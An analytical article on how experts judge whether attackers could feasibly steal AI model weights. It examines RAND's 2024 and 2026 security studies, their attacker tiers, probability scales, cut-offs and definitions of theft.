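# Defining "feasible" when asking experts whether attackers can steal AI model weights

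## Why experts are asked about weight theft, and why "feasible" is ambiguous

In AI security, a feasibility judgment is an expert's view on whether a given kind of attacker could steal a given AI model. Developers and governments use these judgments to set protections. If experts think ordinary criminals could steal the model, the developer needs defences that stop criminals. If they think only a few governments could, someone has to decide whether stopping governments is worth the expense. But "feasible" can mean that the attacker has a good enough chance of succeeding, can afford the attack, can finish it quickly enough, or is unlikely enough to be noticed, and two experts who use the word may not mean the same thing.

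Model weights are a file of numbers that an AI model learns in training, and together these numbers determine what the model can do. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation that studied how developers could protect weights, says that the weights of leading models take up terabytes and are the end product of AI's expensive inputs, which are data, algorithms and computing power. It gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of running the model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand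 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

The developer also cannot disable stolen weights the way a company can disable a stolen password by changing it. The weights work for anyone who has a copy and the machines to run it. Fixing the security flaw or retraining the model does not change the stolen copy. The thief can duplicate it, sell it or post it online, and can use it without any of the monitoring that the developer imposes on its customers.

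### Why judgments stand in for data

Insurers can estimate the odds of a burglary by counting past burglaries, but model weights offer very few known cases to count. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked, and "arguably" a second. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in early 2024.

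The list may also be short because some thefts were never detected or made public. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, meaning patient and well-funded intruders, stay in place for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable of some fifty experts, where participants worried about AI companies in particular. They said many had security closer to that of a university or a startup, and that breaches could go unnoticed for a long time. A developer would therefore see a clean record whether nobody had tried to steal its weights or somebody had succeeded undetected. This isn't evidence that such thefts have happened,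 but it does mean that counting only detected thefts gives too low a figure, by an unknown amount.

Researchers therefore turn to expert elicitation, a planned procedure for getting judgments, often probabilities, from experts when data are scarce. The method is older than AI security. *We're only in it for the knowledge?*, a paper on its use in environmental health, quotes Knol and colleagues, who describe its purpose as informing policies that must be made before conclusive evidence is available.

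Researchers make the problem manageable by dividing it into attack vectors and attacker tiers. An attack vector is one method that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or tricking someone into handing over access (social engineering). A single vector need not complete the theft, since real operations chain several together. An attacker tier is a group of attackers with similar resources and skill. Tiers range from lone amateurs to a major state's best-funded operations. RAND's 2024 study, for instance, asked about 38 vectors and five tiers. Each pairing of a vector with a tier gives one question for an expert.

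### What an ordinary question leaves open

A worried official might ask an expert, "Could a state intelligence service feasibly steal this model's weights?" The expert would have to settle several points before answering, even though the question sounds clear.

- Which service? "A" service may be a typical one or the best in the world.
- Which defences? The developer may have one set today and a much better one next year.
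- How many tries does the service get? Something that usually fails can still work eventually.
- By when?
- At what cost, and does the bill include tools and staff that the service already pays for?
- If the developer notices, does that count as a failure, even though the file is gone?
- What counts as stolen: the whole file, most of it, or a second model trained to imitate the first?

The RAND report uses "feasibly" and related words in several senses. It calls the abuse of a stolen model "eminently feasible", which seems to mean cheap and easy. The next paragraph, labeled "Feasibility", discusses whether securing weights is a tractable problem. In the discussion of attack vectors, feasibility is roughly the likelihood of success. The surrounding text makes each use clear enough, but an expert who is asked a question containing the word "feasibly" doesn't have that context.

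### The clairvoyance test

Practitioners of decision analysis, which Ronald Howard and others developed at Stanford from the 1960s on, test whether a question like this one is clearly defined by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact, including future ones. The question passes if she could answer it without first asking what its words mean.

Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, describe how their group at Stanford Research Institute elicited probabilities from experts. The 1972 conference version of the paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, illustrates the clairvoyant test with wheat. Asked for "the price of wheat" in some year, the clairvoyant would need to know how much wheat, what kind, on what date, at which exchange, and whether the question means the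 buying or the selling price. The paper suggests asking instead for the closing price of durum wheat on June 30, 1975 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, repeat the example with 10,000 bushels of wheat and a date in 1980. The first version omits the quantity, and the second omits the kind of wheat. Traders' conventions may well fill both gaps, but even on a subject much simpler than espionage, the wording of both questions leaves the clairvoyant something to ask.

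The clairvoyant knows everything that will happen, but she still cannot answer the official's question. Suppose she sees that a mid-sized country's service will make four attempts over three years. The third copies 60% of the file before the developer's staff notice and cut the connection. The fourth copies all of it, at a cost of $40 million, and the developer finds out eight months later. To say whether the service could "feasibly steal" the weights, she needs to be told whether the fourth try counts, whether $40 million is too much, and whether three years is too long.

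The word "could" makes the problem worse. If no service ever tries, there is no outcome to check, but the official would not accept "nobody tried" as a "no". A questioner can avoid this by adding a condition: if this service mounted one operation against these defences, would it hold a complete copy by this date? The clairvoyant must then know what would have happened as well as what did. That stretches the thought experiment somewhat, but she doesn't need to ask what the words mean.

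A question can pass the test and still be hard to check. "Will a complete copy of this file exist outside the developer's control on December 31, 2027?" comes close to passing, but the developer might never learn the answer. Experts also should not have to fill every gap in a question. Staël von Holstein and Matheson separate state variables, which the environment controls, from decision variables, which the decision maker controls, and hold that it makes sense to ask for probabilities only about state variables. The developer chooses its own defences, so an expert who has to guess them is forecasting the developer's budget as well as the attacker's skill.

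People mostly answer a question even when it fails the test. In the conference paper, Spetzler and Staël von Holstein describe experts who rely on unstated assumptions. For example, a forecaster does not consider strikes, price controls or war, and when one of them upsets the forecast, he is less surprised than he should be because he never felt responsible for including them. A security expert who says "not feasible" while picturing a single attempt this year is also relying on an unstated assumption.

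### Same words, different numbers

Some sixty years of research on probability words suggests that a shared professional background is not enough to make experts interpret an undefined "feasible" the same way.

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked over the text, describes what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964). A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him how likely an attack the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%, and the chairman was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had agreed on the sentence together, what probability each had had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

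That anecdote concerns only one sentence, but Kent also noticed an ambiguity in "possible" that applies to the similar word "feasible". Some people use "possible" for anything that is neither certain nor impossible, whatever the odds. Others use it for a low probability, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent. Kent wanted analysts to use the word only in the first sense and never put an adjective in front of it, but he did not succeed.

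Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers marked what chance out of 100 each expression conveyed. Wark counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people came within 10 points of the most common answer. "Probably" met that threshold, with 90% of analysts close to 75. "Could" fell short at 60%, as did "possibly" at 53% and "serious possibility" at 49%, where the answers had two separate peaks. "Feasible" was not among the 41 expressions surveyed, but those closest to it in meaning fell short of the threshold. The survey was informal, and Wark suspected that many people who dislike numerical definitions had not replied.

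David Budescu and colleagues ran a far larger test on the vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which publishes a numerical range for each of its terms, such as 66 to 100% for "likely" and 90 to 100% for "very likely". They took eight sentences from the panel's fourth report, two each for "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and showed them to lay readers in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. For each sentence, readers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors intended. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* reports that readers' interpretations were closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, for both the likely and the unlikely terms. Similarly, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that "very likely" averaged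 84%, below the IPCC's minimum of 90%.

A published definition helps less than one would hope. Budescu and colleagues found that giving readers the IPCC's conversion table only slightly reduced the mismatch, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Experts may also be used to different official tables. NATO's "likely" covers 60 to 90%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, and its "highly likely" covers anything over 90%. A 95% chance therefore falls within the IPCC's "likely" but above NATO's.

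*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several literature reviews suggest each person uses a probability word fairly consistently, but differs a lot from the next person. Other studies dispute the consistency. If people are consistent, asking the same expert twice won't reveal that other experts use the word differently. People also read vague terms differently when the outcome is memorable or severe, which *Verbal probabilities* lists as a known effect of context. An expert who thinks a stolen model could help kill a great many people might call a 5% chance of theft "feasible", yet use the word differently about a stolen laptop. These studies didn't test that case or the word "feasible", so we can only expect the same problems by analogy. But "feasible" seems more ambiguous than "likely", because readers of "likely" at least agree that it refers to a probability.

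### Disagreement about the world and disagreement about the question

When two experts give different answers, then, there are two quite different things that may have happened.

Let *q* be the precise event an expert pictures, *p(q)* the probability she gives it, and *t* the lowest probability she would call feasible. She answers "yes" when *p(q)* ≥ *t*. Any limits on cost, time or detection are part of *q*, as in "the service obtains a full copy within two years, for under $50 million, unnoticed." Two experts disagree about the world if they give the same *q* different probabilities, and about what the question means if they differ in *q* or *t*. They can disagree about both at once.

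Disagreement about the world is healthy. Staël von Holstein and Matheson treat a probability as an encoding of what a person knows, so two people with different information can properly give different probabilities to the same quantity. A former intelligence officer and a developer's head of security have seen different things, and this is why one asks both. Disagreement about the question carries no such information, and in a table of results it looks exactly the same. Here are three invented experts who all picture the same attempt against the same defences:

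| Expert | Probability of success | Takes "feasible" to mean | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | at least a 10% chance | Yes |
| B | 30% | more likely than not | No |
| C | 70% | more likely than not | Yes |

A and B believe the same thing but give opposite answers because they define "feasible" differently. A and C both call the theft feasible, though C thinks success is more than twice as likely as A does. Only B and C have a dispute that evidence could settle. The survey result is that two of the three experts call the theft feasible. With the same beliefs about the facts, all three would have said so using A's meaning, and only one using B's. A developer who relied on this result to decide whether to pay for stronger defences would be basing the decision on which definitions the experts happened to use.

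The two kinds of disagreement also need different remedies. Experts who disagree about the world can share evidence, and any gap that remains between their answers reflects real uncertainty. Sharing evidence doesn't help if they are answering different questions, so the questioner has to specify *q* and *t* and ask again.

Experts in real elicitations do interpret the same questions differently. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two flame-retardant chemicals, reports that the experts defined "policy action" differently, even though the study was meant to inform policy. The experts also thought that differing interpretations of the questionnaire may have influenced the responses. If a form records only the answers, nobody can tell afterwards how much of the spread came from differing interpretations.

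## How RAND's studies turned feasibility into a score

RAND tried to avoid this problem in its 2024 study by giving the experts a written definition of what they were rating and attaching percentages to the five-point scale. These steps remove much of the ambiguity in "feasible", but RAND's later decision about which scores count as feasible brings some of it back.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, who carried out the study, sort attackers into five tiers. They call the tiers operational capacities, number them OC1 to OC5, and define each one by the size of the operation:

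| Tier | Who carries out the operation | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with a state's resources | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, some with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

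OC3 also covers insiders, who have less money and skill than a criminal gang but already have access to the company's systems. The study scores the feasibility of each of the 190 pairings of attacker tier and attack vector from 1 to 5.

### How the experts produced the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Another four used to work at such companies. Six were government national security staff who specialise in information security, six were prominent people in the security industry, and two were specialists in insider threats.

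RAND drew up the tiers in consultation with experts and then compiled the vectors, mostly from published literature and the experts' suggestions. It included a vector if it found evidence of successful use. Without public evidence, it could still include a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several of them vouched for real cases that had never become public.

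RAND first derived tentative scores from the experts' own estimates. It then showed the experts these scores and asked what they would change. Finally, it held in-person workshops where the experts could discuss the scores with one another and comment again.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. This was a sensible use of their time, but it makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose the tentative score for bribery at some tier is 3, and six experts look at it. Two say it should be 5, and the other four say nothing. If those four agree with the 3, the average is about 3.7, which rounds to 4. If they skipped the question because they know nothing about bribery, the only opinions on record are the two 5s. The published table gives one number per cell without saying how many people commented on it,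 so readers can't tell which cells rest on many opinions and which on two. Experts who see a score before giving their own may also stay closer to it than they otherwise would.

RAND describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. This is roughly an average, but RAND didn't calculate it by formula because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Working without a formula was probably unavoidable with this kind of material, but it means someone else with the same interview notes could have arrived at a different score.

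RAND also set aside any claim directly contradicted by existing evidence. It gives the example of calling a vector infeasible for a tier when there are multiple known cases of attackers in that tier using it. This makes sense if "infeasible" means impossible, but the scale measures probability, and its lowest score covers everything up to 20%. If attackers in a tier succeed in five of a hundred attempts, there are multiple known cases, but the lowest score is still correct. The rule probably raises scores more often than it lowers them, because a few successes are enough to refute "infeasible", and refuting "feasible" would take more than a few failures.

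Appendix D of RAND's report lists the questions for the initial interviews, and none of them calls for a probability or contains the word "feasible". The interviewers asked which threats developers should be addressing, which of these were underappreciated, and whether there were public examples of particular attack vectors succeeding. They asked which security measures the expert would most advocate for, taking costs into account. They also asked what the expert thought of the more controversial suggestions they had already heard, and whom else they should talk to. RAND calls the protocol informal, and the interviewers varied the phrasing and sometimes left questions out, depending on the expert.

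The scoring took place outside this protocol, in follow-up exchanges where RAND gave experts the table "to fill in or suggest changes to the feasibility scores". The closest thing to a published rating question is therefore a box of definitions titled "Interpreting the Capability Scores", which RAND says it also gave to the experts during discussions and feedback rounds.

### What a score stands for

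A note under the table ties each score to a band of probabilities. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Here are four of the 38 rows, as Nevo and colleagues give them:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
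| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

So an amateur who tries to trick an employee has about an even chance of succeeding, and a criminal gang that tries bribery has a 60 to 80% chance. But a percentage needs an event, and the box of definitions supplies it:

- The score is the chance that a single operation succeeds, so the chance that at least one of many operations succeeds is higher.
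- The target is an average technology company with only the protections that are available everywhere, which RAND calls security level 1 (SL1).
- If the point of a vector is to overcome a particular defence, the target has that defence.
- An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them.
- The weakness must exist, the attacker must be able to exploit it, and the attacker must be willing to go ahead when stealing the weights requires it.
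- The score describes whichever actor in the tier is best at this attack, although the note under the table speaks of an "arbitrary" one.
- The score describes feasibility at the time of the study, and it may change.

These clauses and the tiers' limits on time and money resolve most of the questions the worried official left open. The question about being noticed remains open because the box doesn't mention detection.

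The clause about willingness can change the score a lot. RAND wants the probability that all three conditions hold together, so an expert would have to multiply three probabilities. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the weakness exists, a 90% chance that the attacker could exploit it if it does, and a 25% chance that the attacker would then be willing to. The product is 18%, a score of 1. Without the last factor it would be 72%, a score of 4. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact and still differ by three points if one follows the clause and the other considers only ability.

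This is probably why military takeover gets only a 2 for OC5. The most powerful states have enough soldiers to seize a data centre, but they may not be willing to use them to steal model weights. A developer that reads the 2 as a measure of strength will misunderstand it. Willingness can change faster than ability, for instance if the model becomes much more valuable.

Neighbouring bands on the scale share their endpoints, so an expert who believes the chance is exactly 20% could choose either 1 or 2. This matters because people like round numbers. The scale also has no way to express a very small chance. An amateur with $1,000 gets a 1 for finding and exploiting a zero-day (a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about), which skilled amateurs occasionally do, and the same score for taking over a data centre by military force, which they don't do.

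### Which scores count as feasible

RAND used the scores to help decide which defences belong in which of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should thwart the attacker tier of the same number. Measures against a vector go into the lowest level whose matching tier scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so measures against it belong in SL3. Candidate placement first scores above 1 at OC4, so measures against it belong in SL4. Social engineering already scores 3 for amateurs (OC1), so defences against it start at SL1.

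RAND describes its levels as informed by the scores rather than directly implied by them. It also considered how measures interact and the need for several layers of defence, and it revised the levels repeatedly with the experts. Still, setting the levels is the step that turns experts' judgments into recommendations for developers.

The cut-off between scores of 1 and 2 is a 20% chance of success. RAND calls a vector "likely infeasible" for a tier if it scores 1 for that tier, and "likely feasible" if it scores higher. An attack with a 25% chance of success is therefore "likely feasible", though it will probably fail. One that works about one time in seven (15%) is "likely infeasible". In the notation of the previous section, RAND has fixed the threshold *t* at 20% for everyone, which is much better than letting each expert choose their own. But RAND could have chosen another threshold,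 which would have given different requirements.

One can test this by counting, for each tier, how many of the 38 vectors would be feasible at different cut-offs. The published scores are bands, so some of the counts are ranges:

| Tier | Above 5% | Above 20% (RAND's cut-off) | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 to 38 | 10 | 0 to 3 |
| OC2 | 15 to 38 | 15 | 2 to 5 |
| OC3 | 29 to 38 | 29 | 13 to 19 |
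| OC4 | 37 to 38 | 37 | 18 to 29 |
| OC5 | 38 | 38 | 29 to 36 |

At a 50% cut-off, the number of vectors feasible for criminal gangs and insiders would fall from 29 to between 13 and 19, depending on the six vectors with a score of 3, which could lie on either side of 50%. Amateurs would keep at most three of their ten. Some vectors would stay at the same level, such as bribery, which has a score of 4 at SL3. Candidate placement might move up from SL4 to SL5. Military takeover would drop out of the levels, since even the strongest tier has at most a 40% chance.

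The effect of a 5% cut-off is much harder to work out, because 61 of the 190 scores in the table are 1s, and each could mean anything from practically zero to 19%. Amateurs might have anywhere from 10 to 38 feasible vectors. The top of that range is implausible, since it includes the military takeover, but one can't rule it out from the scores alone. A developer that wants to guard against one-in-ten threats would have to ask the experts again.

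One simple way to judge the 20% threshold is to compare the cost of a security measure with the loss it would prevent. If a measure costs *C* and would completely prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth buying when the probability *p* of that loss satisfies *p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. For a loss of $200 million, about the reported training cost of Gemini Ultra, a $10 million measure is worth buying if the probability is above 5%, a $40 million measure if it is above 20%, and a $100 million measure if it is above 50%.

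Real decisions are more complicated than this calculation, because few measures remove a risk completely and a successful vector may be only one step towards the weights. Misuse of a stolen model could also do far more damage than the loss of the training budget, which points towards a lower cut-off for dangerous models. Still, the calculation shows that no single cut-off suits both cheap and expensive measures. The 20% cut-off stands out mainly because the lowest band ends there. It seems defensible for sorting defences into rough levels for many companies at once, as RAND was doing, but it is a weak basis for telling one company that it can ignore an attack.

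RAND describes its scores as rough, rounded averages of expert opinion. Near the cut-off, whether an attack counts as feasible can depend on whether one averages the experts' scores or their probability estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance of success at 2%, 2% and 41%. Their scores are 1, 1 and 3, which average about 1.7 and round to 2, so the attack is feasible. Averaging the percentages instead gives 15%, which is a score of 1, so the attack is infeasible.

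### Eight vectors or nine?

RAND uses the cut-off to count the attacks that separate states from everyone else. It says that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3, with a score of 1, but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. The table in Nevo and colleagues has nine such rows:

- intentional backdoors in the products or protocols that control access;
- model extraction, which means working out a model's weights by querying it;
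- side-channel attacks, which read data from signals that the hardware leaks;
- evasion of physical access controls;
- penetration of physical hardware security;
- armed break-in;
- military takeover;
- candidate placement;
- organisational leverage attacks, which put pressure on the company through those with influence over it.

Eight of these rise above 1 at OC4, while military takeover does so only at OC5. RAND may have counted only OC4, which would make its figure of eight correct, or someone may have changed a score after the count. The report's summary gives another figure, "about a dozen" vectors that are likely infeasible for nonstate attackers and feasible for states.

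The discrepancy doesn't affect the security levels, which don't depend on this count. But it can mislead the many readers who read only a summary, because a dozen is a third more than the table supports. A stricter cut-off doesn't explain the difference, since the same count would give 17 if "feasible" required a score of at least 3.

### The 2026 study and its two scales

RAND has since applied the same framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. A researcher can sometimes give away such an insight in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 20, 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five security levels for insights, matched to the same five attacker tiers.

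The study had twenty participants. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. Two weeks before the workshop, the researchers sent out worksheets introducing the key definitions and asked participants to rate how feasible each attack was and how well each security measure worked. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They used the ratings to calculate "gap scores", which compare the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences, and adjusted the security levels based on these scores.

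Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the rating scale in two different ways. In the methods chapter, they write that experts rated each vector's feasibility on a binary scale, and that the researchers then aggregated the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. In the next chapter, they write that experts rated each vector for each tier from 1 to 5, using the method of the 2024 study. The two accounts might describe different exercises, such as the worksheets and the workshop, or the second might be a loose description of the scores after conversion; the text supports either reading.

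The study refers readers to Appendix A for its method, but that appendix describes the worksheets, workshop and interviews without giving a rule for turning yes-or-no answers into five points. The study says the full scores are in Appendix D, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation (dividing secrets among separate groups of staff) and contains no scores. The list of tables doesn't include a table of scores either. Perhaps an editor moved or cut an appendix late in production and nobody updated the references.

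The missing rule matters because a binary answer and a probability carry different information. The obvious way to convert yes-or-no answers is to take the share of experts who said yes and divide it into five equal bands, so that up to 20% of experts gives a 1 and more than 80% gives a 5. Nothing in the study confirms that the researchers did this. But if they did, the score measures how many experts think the probability is above their threshold *t*, and the probability itself has disappeared. Here is how the two scales would treat some invented panels:

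| What the experts believe | Threshold *t* | Score from probability | Score from share of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 55% | 50% | 3 | 5 |
| All say 45% | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| All say 15% | 10% | 1 | 5 |
| Half say 5%, half say 95% | 50% | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, everyone thinks the attack is slightly more likely to succeed than to fail, so everyone answers "feasible" and the score based on the share of experts is 5. The same belief scores 3 on the 2024 probability scale. If everyone lowers their estimate by ten points, as in the second row, the probability score stays at 3, but the share-based score falls to 1. In the third row, the same attack gets the lowest possible score by one method and the highest by the other, which is the most worrying result for anyone comparing the two studies.

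The gap scores could have the same problem. Suppose a gap is the attack's score minus the defence's score, and the defence scores 3. For the panel in the first row, scoring the attack by the share of experts gives a gap of 2, which suggests that the security level is too weak, while scoring it by the probability gives a gap of 0, which suggests that the level is about right. The experts also rated the defences on the binary scale, so the defence scores might shift too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

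A cut-off at 1 would also mean something different. In 2024 it separated attacks with less than a 20% chance of success from the rest. If the new study applied the same cut-off to the share of experts, five participants out of twenty would be enough to make an attack count as feasible.

The uncertainty affects some of the study's most striking findings. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, participants rated human intelligence threats, such as bribery and getting employees to talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. In RAND's 2024 study, all five vectors in that category scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2. Attacks through outside software that a company builds into its own code also scored 1 for amateurs in 2024, but in 2026 they "scored highly across all capability levels".

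Much of this rise may be real. It is easier to get a researcher to mention an idea than to hand over terabytes of data, and the new list adds vectors such as former employees and drawing information out of people in conversation. Different experts took part, and attackers may have better tools than they did two years earlier. But a change of scale could produce the same pattern even if nobody's beliefs changed. If every participant thought an amateur had a 15% chance of getting something useful out of an employee, and was willing to call that feasible, the attack would go from a 1 to a 5. Publishing the conversion rule, and the number of experts who said yes for each of the 220 pairings of vector and tier, would let readers see how much of the rise is due to the scale.

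## What counts as a successful theft, and from whom

Experts who use the same scale can still be rating different events. "Stealing the weights" could mean any of these:

- **A useful step.** The attacker gains something that brings the weights closer, such as an employee's password.
- **Access to the weights.** The attacker can read or use the file where it is, on the developer's machines.
- **A complete usable copy.** The whole file is outside the developer's control, in a form that would work on suitable machines.
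- **A copy the thief can run.** The thief also has those machines and knows the model's architecture.

Each event requires the ones above it, so it can't be more likely than they are. Suppose an expert gives a criminal gang a 70% chance of a useful step, 30% of access, 15% of a complete copy and 12% of a copy it can run. On RAND's scale, her answers would be 4, 2, 1 and 1. At RAND's 20% cut-off, she would call the theft feasible if she took "theft" to mean a useful step or access, but infeasible if she took it to mean either kind of copy.

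Gaining access to the weights differs from obtaining a copy mainly because the file is so large. An intruder may be able to read the weights without being able to move several terabytes out of the building. RAND assumes that the size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Among other measures, Nevo and colleagues want developers to start work on a physical limit on how much data can flow between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world.

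A thief may also have a copy of a model but be unable to run it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", but that is true only if the adversary already has enough computing power. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. It could still run the model for its own purposes. Anyone asking experts whether a thief could run a stolen model therefore needs to specify how many copies the thief would run, or for how many users.

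### Four hard cases

These cases fall near the boundaries:

| What the thief has | Useful step | Access to the weights | Complete usable copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the file | Yes | Yes, to that part | No |
| A version from earlier in training | Yes | Only to that version | Only of that version |
| The encrypted file without its key | Yes | No | No |
| An imitation trained on the model's outputs | Only if imitation counts as theft | No | No |

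The share of the file that a thief copies is a poor guide to what the copy can do. A model's calculations run in sequence, so a copy missing the weights for the last tenth of them will generally produce nonsense. But a thief could also halve the file's size by rounding every number to half as many bits, as engineers routinely do to cut running costs, and the model may work almost as well. It is safer to define "complete" by what the copy can do, for instance by requiring it to come close to the original's results on tests chosen in advance.

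Engineers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* is a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. It counts a checkpoint that represents at least 70% of the training. This threshold is less precise than it looks because a later clause also admits a checkpoint with "frontier capabilities", meaning abilities close to those of the best models. A very capable checkpoint at 60% would fail the first clause but pass the second.

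The share of training a stolen checkpoint has completed can also be misleading. After the main training run, developers improve a model further, for example by training it on people's ratings of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say such techniques can greatly improve a model, typically at low cost. A thief with a checkpoint saved just before this stage might be able to do much of the remaining work.

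A stolen encrypted file isn't a usable copy without its key. It still brings the thief closer to one, because the developer can't take the file back. If the thief gets the key two years later, the theft is complete on that day. If a question has a deadline, it should therefore be whether the thief will have both the file and the key by then.

The most contentious case is distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. No weights leave the developer, and the second model has different ones, but some people still call it stealing. Lawfare reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology". Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* describes a paper suggesting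 that Chinese companies improved two models, one of them Moonshot's Kimi K3, with American models' reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers). The researchers called their results "suggestive but inconclusive". Experts who accepted conclusive evidence of distillation could still disagree about whether it was theft.

In RAND's 2024 study, which covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, Nevo and colleagues include distillation and score it 1 for the two lowest tiers, 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 for OC5. But RAND defines success as a direct contribution to stealing the weights, which doesn't fit an attack that doesn't access them. RAND's box of definitions also doesn't specify how good the imitation must be. A state could easily build a model that copies another's style, but matching the original at everything would be much harder. The score of 2 for OC4 could therefore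 be far too low or about right, depending on which of these the experts had in mind.

### Why RAND counts a step

RAND's definition works better for the other vectors. In RAND's example, an attacker uses a software flaw to run code on a company device. The attack fails if the device has no useful permissions, but succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more attacks must follow.

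RAND wanted to know which methods a developer has to defend against, and for that purpose it makes sense to count a step towards theft as a success, because real operations chain several vectors together. Tricking an employee into revealing a password doesn't by itself deliver terabytes of data. If only a complete theft counted, social engineering might score 1 even for criminal gangs. Under RAND's rule for setting security levels, SL3 would then leave out defences against social engineering, even though a gang may well begin that way.

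The drawback is that some steps bring attackers much closer to the weights than others. For OC5, armed break-in and password cracking both score 4, but a successful break-in puts the attackers next to the machines, while a cracked password may give them only one employee's account.

The word "directly" is also ambiguous. A receptionist's password might let an attacker send convincing emails to the engineers. One expert could count getting the password as direct progress, while another could count it only once an engineer falls for one of the emails.

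### From steps to a whole theft

To estimate the chance of a whole theft, one has to combine the steps. Suppose a theft requires three, and each scores 4, which here means a 60 to 80% chance of success given that the steps before it have worked. The probability of the theft is then

P(theft) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2).

At the low end this is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. At the high end it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Three steps that each score 4 therefore make a theft that would score 2 or 3. The same calculation for other scores, and for a theft that takes five steps, gives these ranges:

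| Score of every step | Theft in three steps | Theft in five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 to 6% | 0.03 to 1% |
| 3 | 6 to 22% | 1 to 8% |
| 4 | 22 to 51% | 8 to 33% |
| 5 | 51 to 100% | 33 to 100% |

Under RAND's cut-off, a step that scores 3 is "likely feasible". But a theft that needs three such steps has at most a 22% chance of success, and nearly all of its probability range is below 20%.

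Someone who reads the scores as theft probabilities will overestimate the danger from any one chain of steps and may overspend on preventing it. Suppose again that a theft would cost $200 million and a measure would prevent it completely. If a developer takes a 4 to mean a 70% chance of theft, it can justify spending up to $140 million on the measure. If 70% is instead the chance that each of three steps succeeds, the chance of theft is 34%, which justifies spending only $69 million.

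The published scores don't fit the formula exactly, however. RAND asks experts to take into account whether the attacker can perform "other attacks that are prerequisites for this one". An expert who does this fully has already lowered her score for step 3 to allow for failures at steps 1 and 2. Multiplying would then count those failures twice, and the chance of the theft would be her score for the last step, 60 to 80%. The table of scores doesn't show how much the experts adjusted for earlier steps, so the range of 22 to 51% holds only if they scored each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

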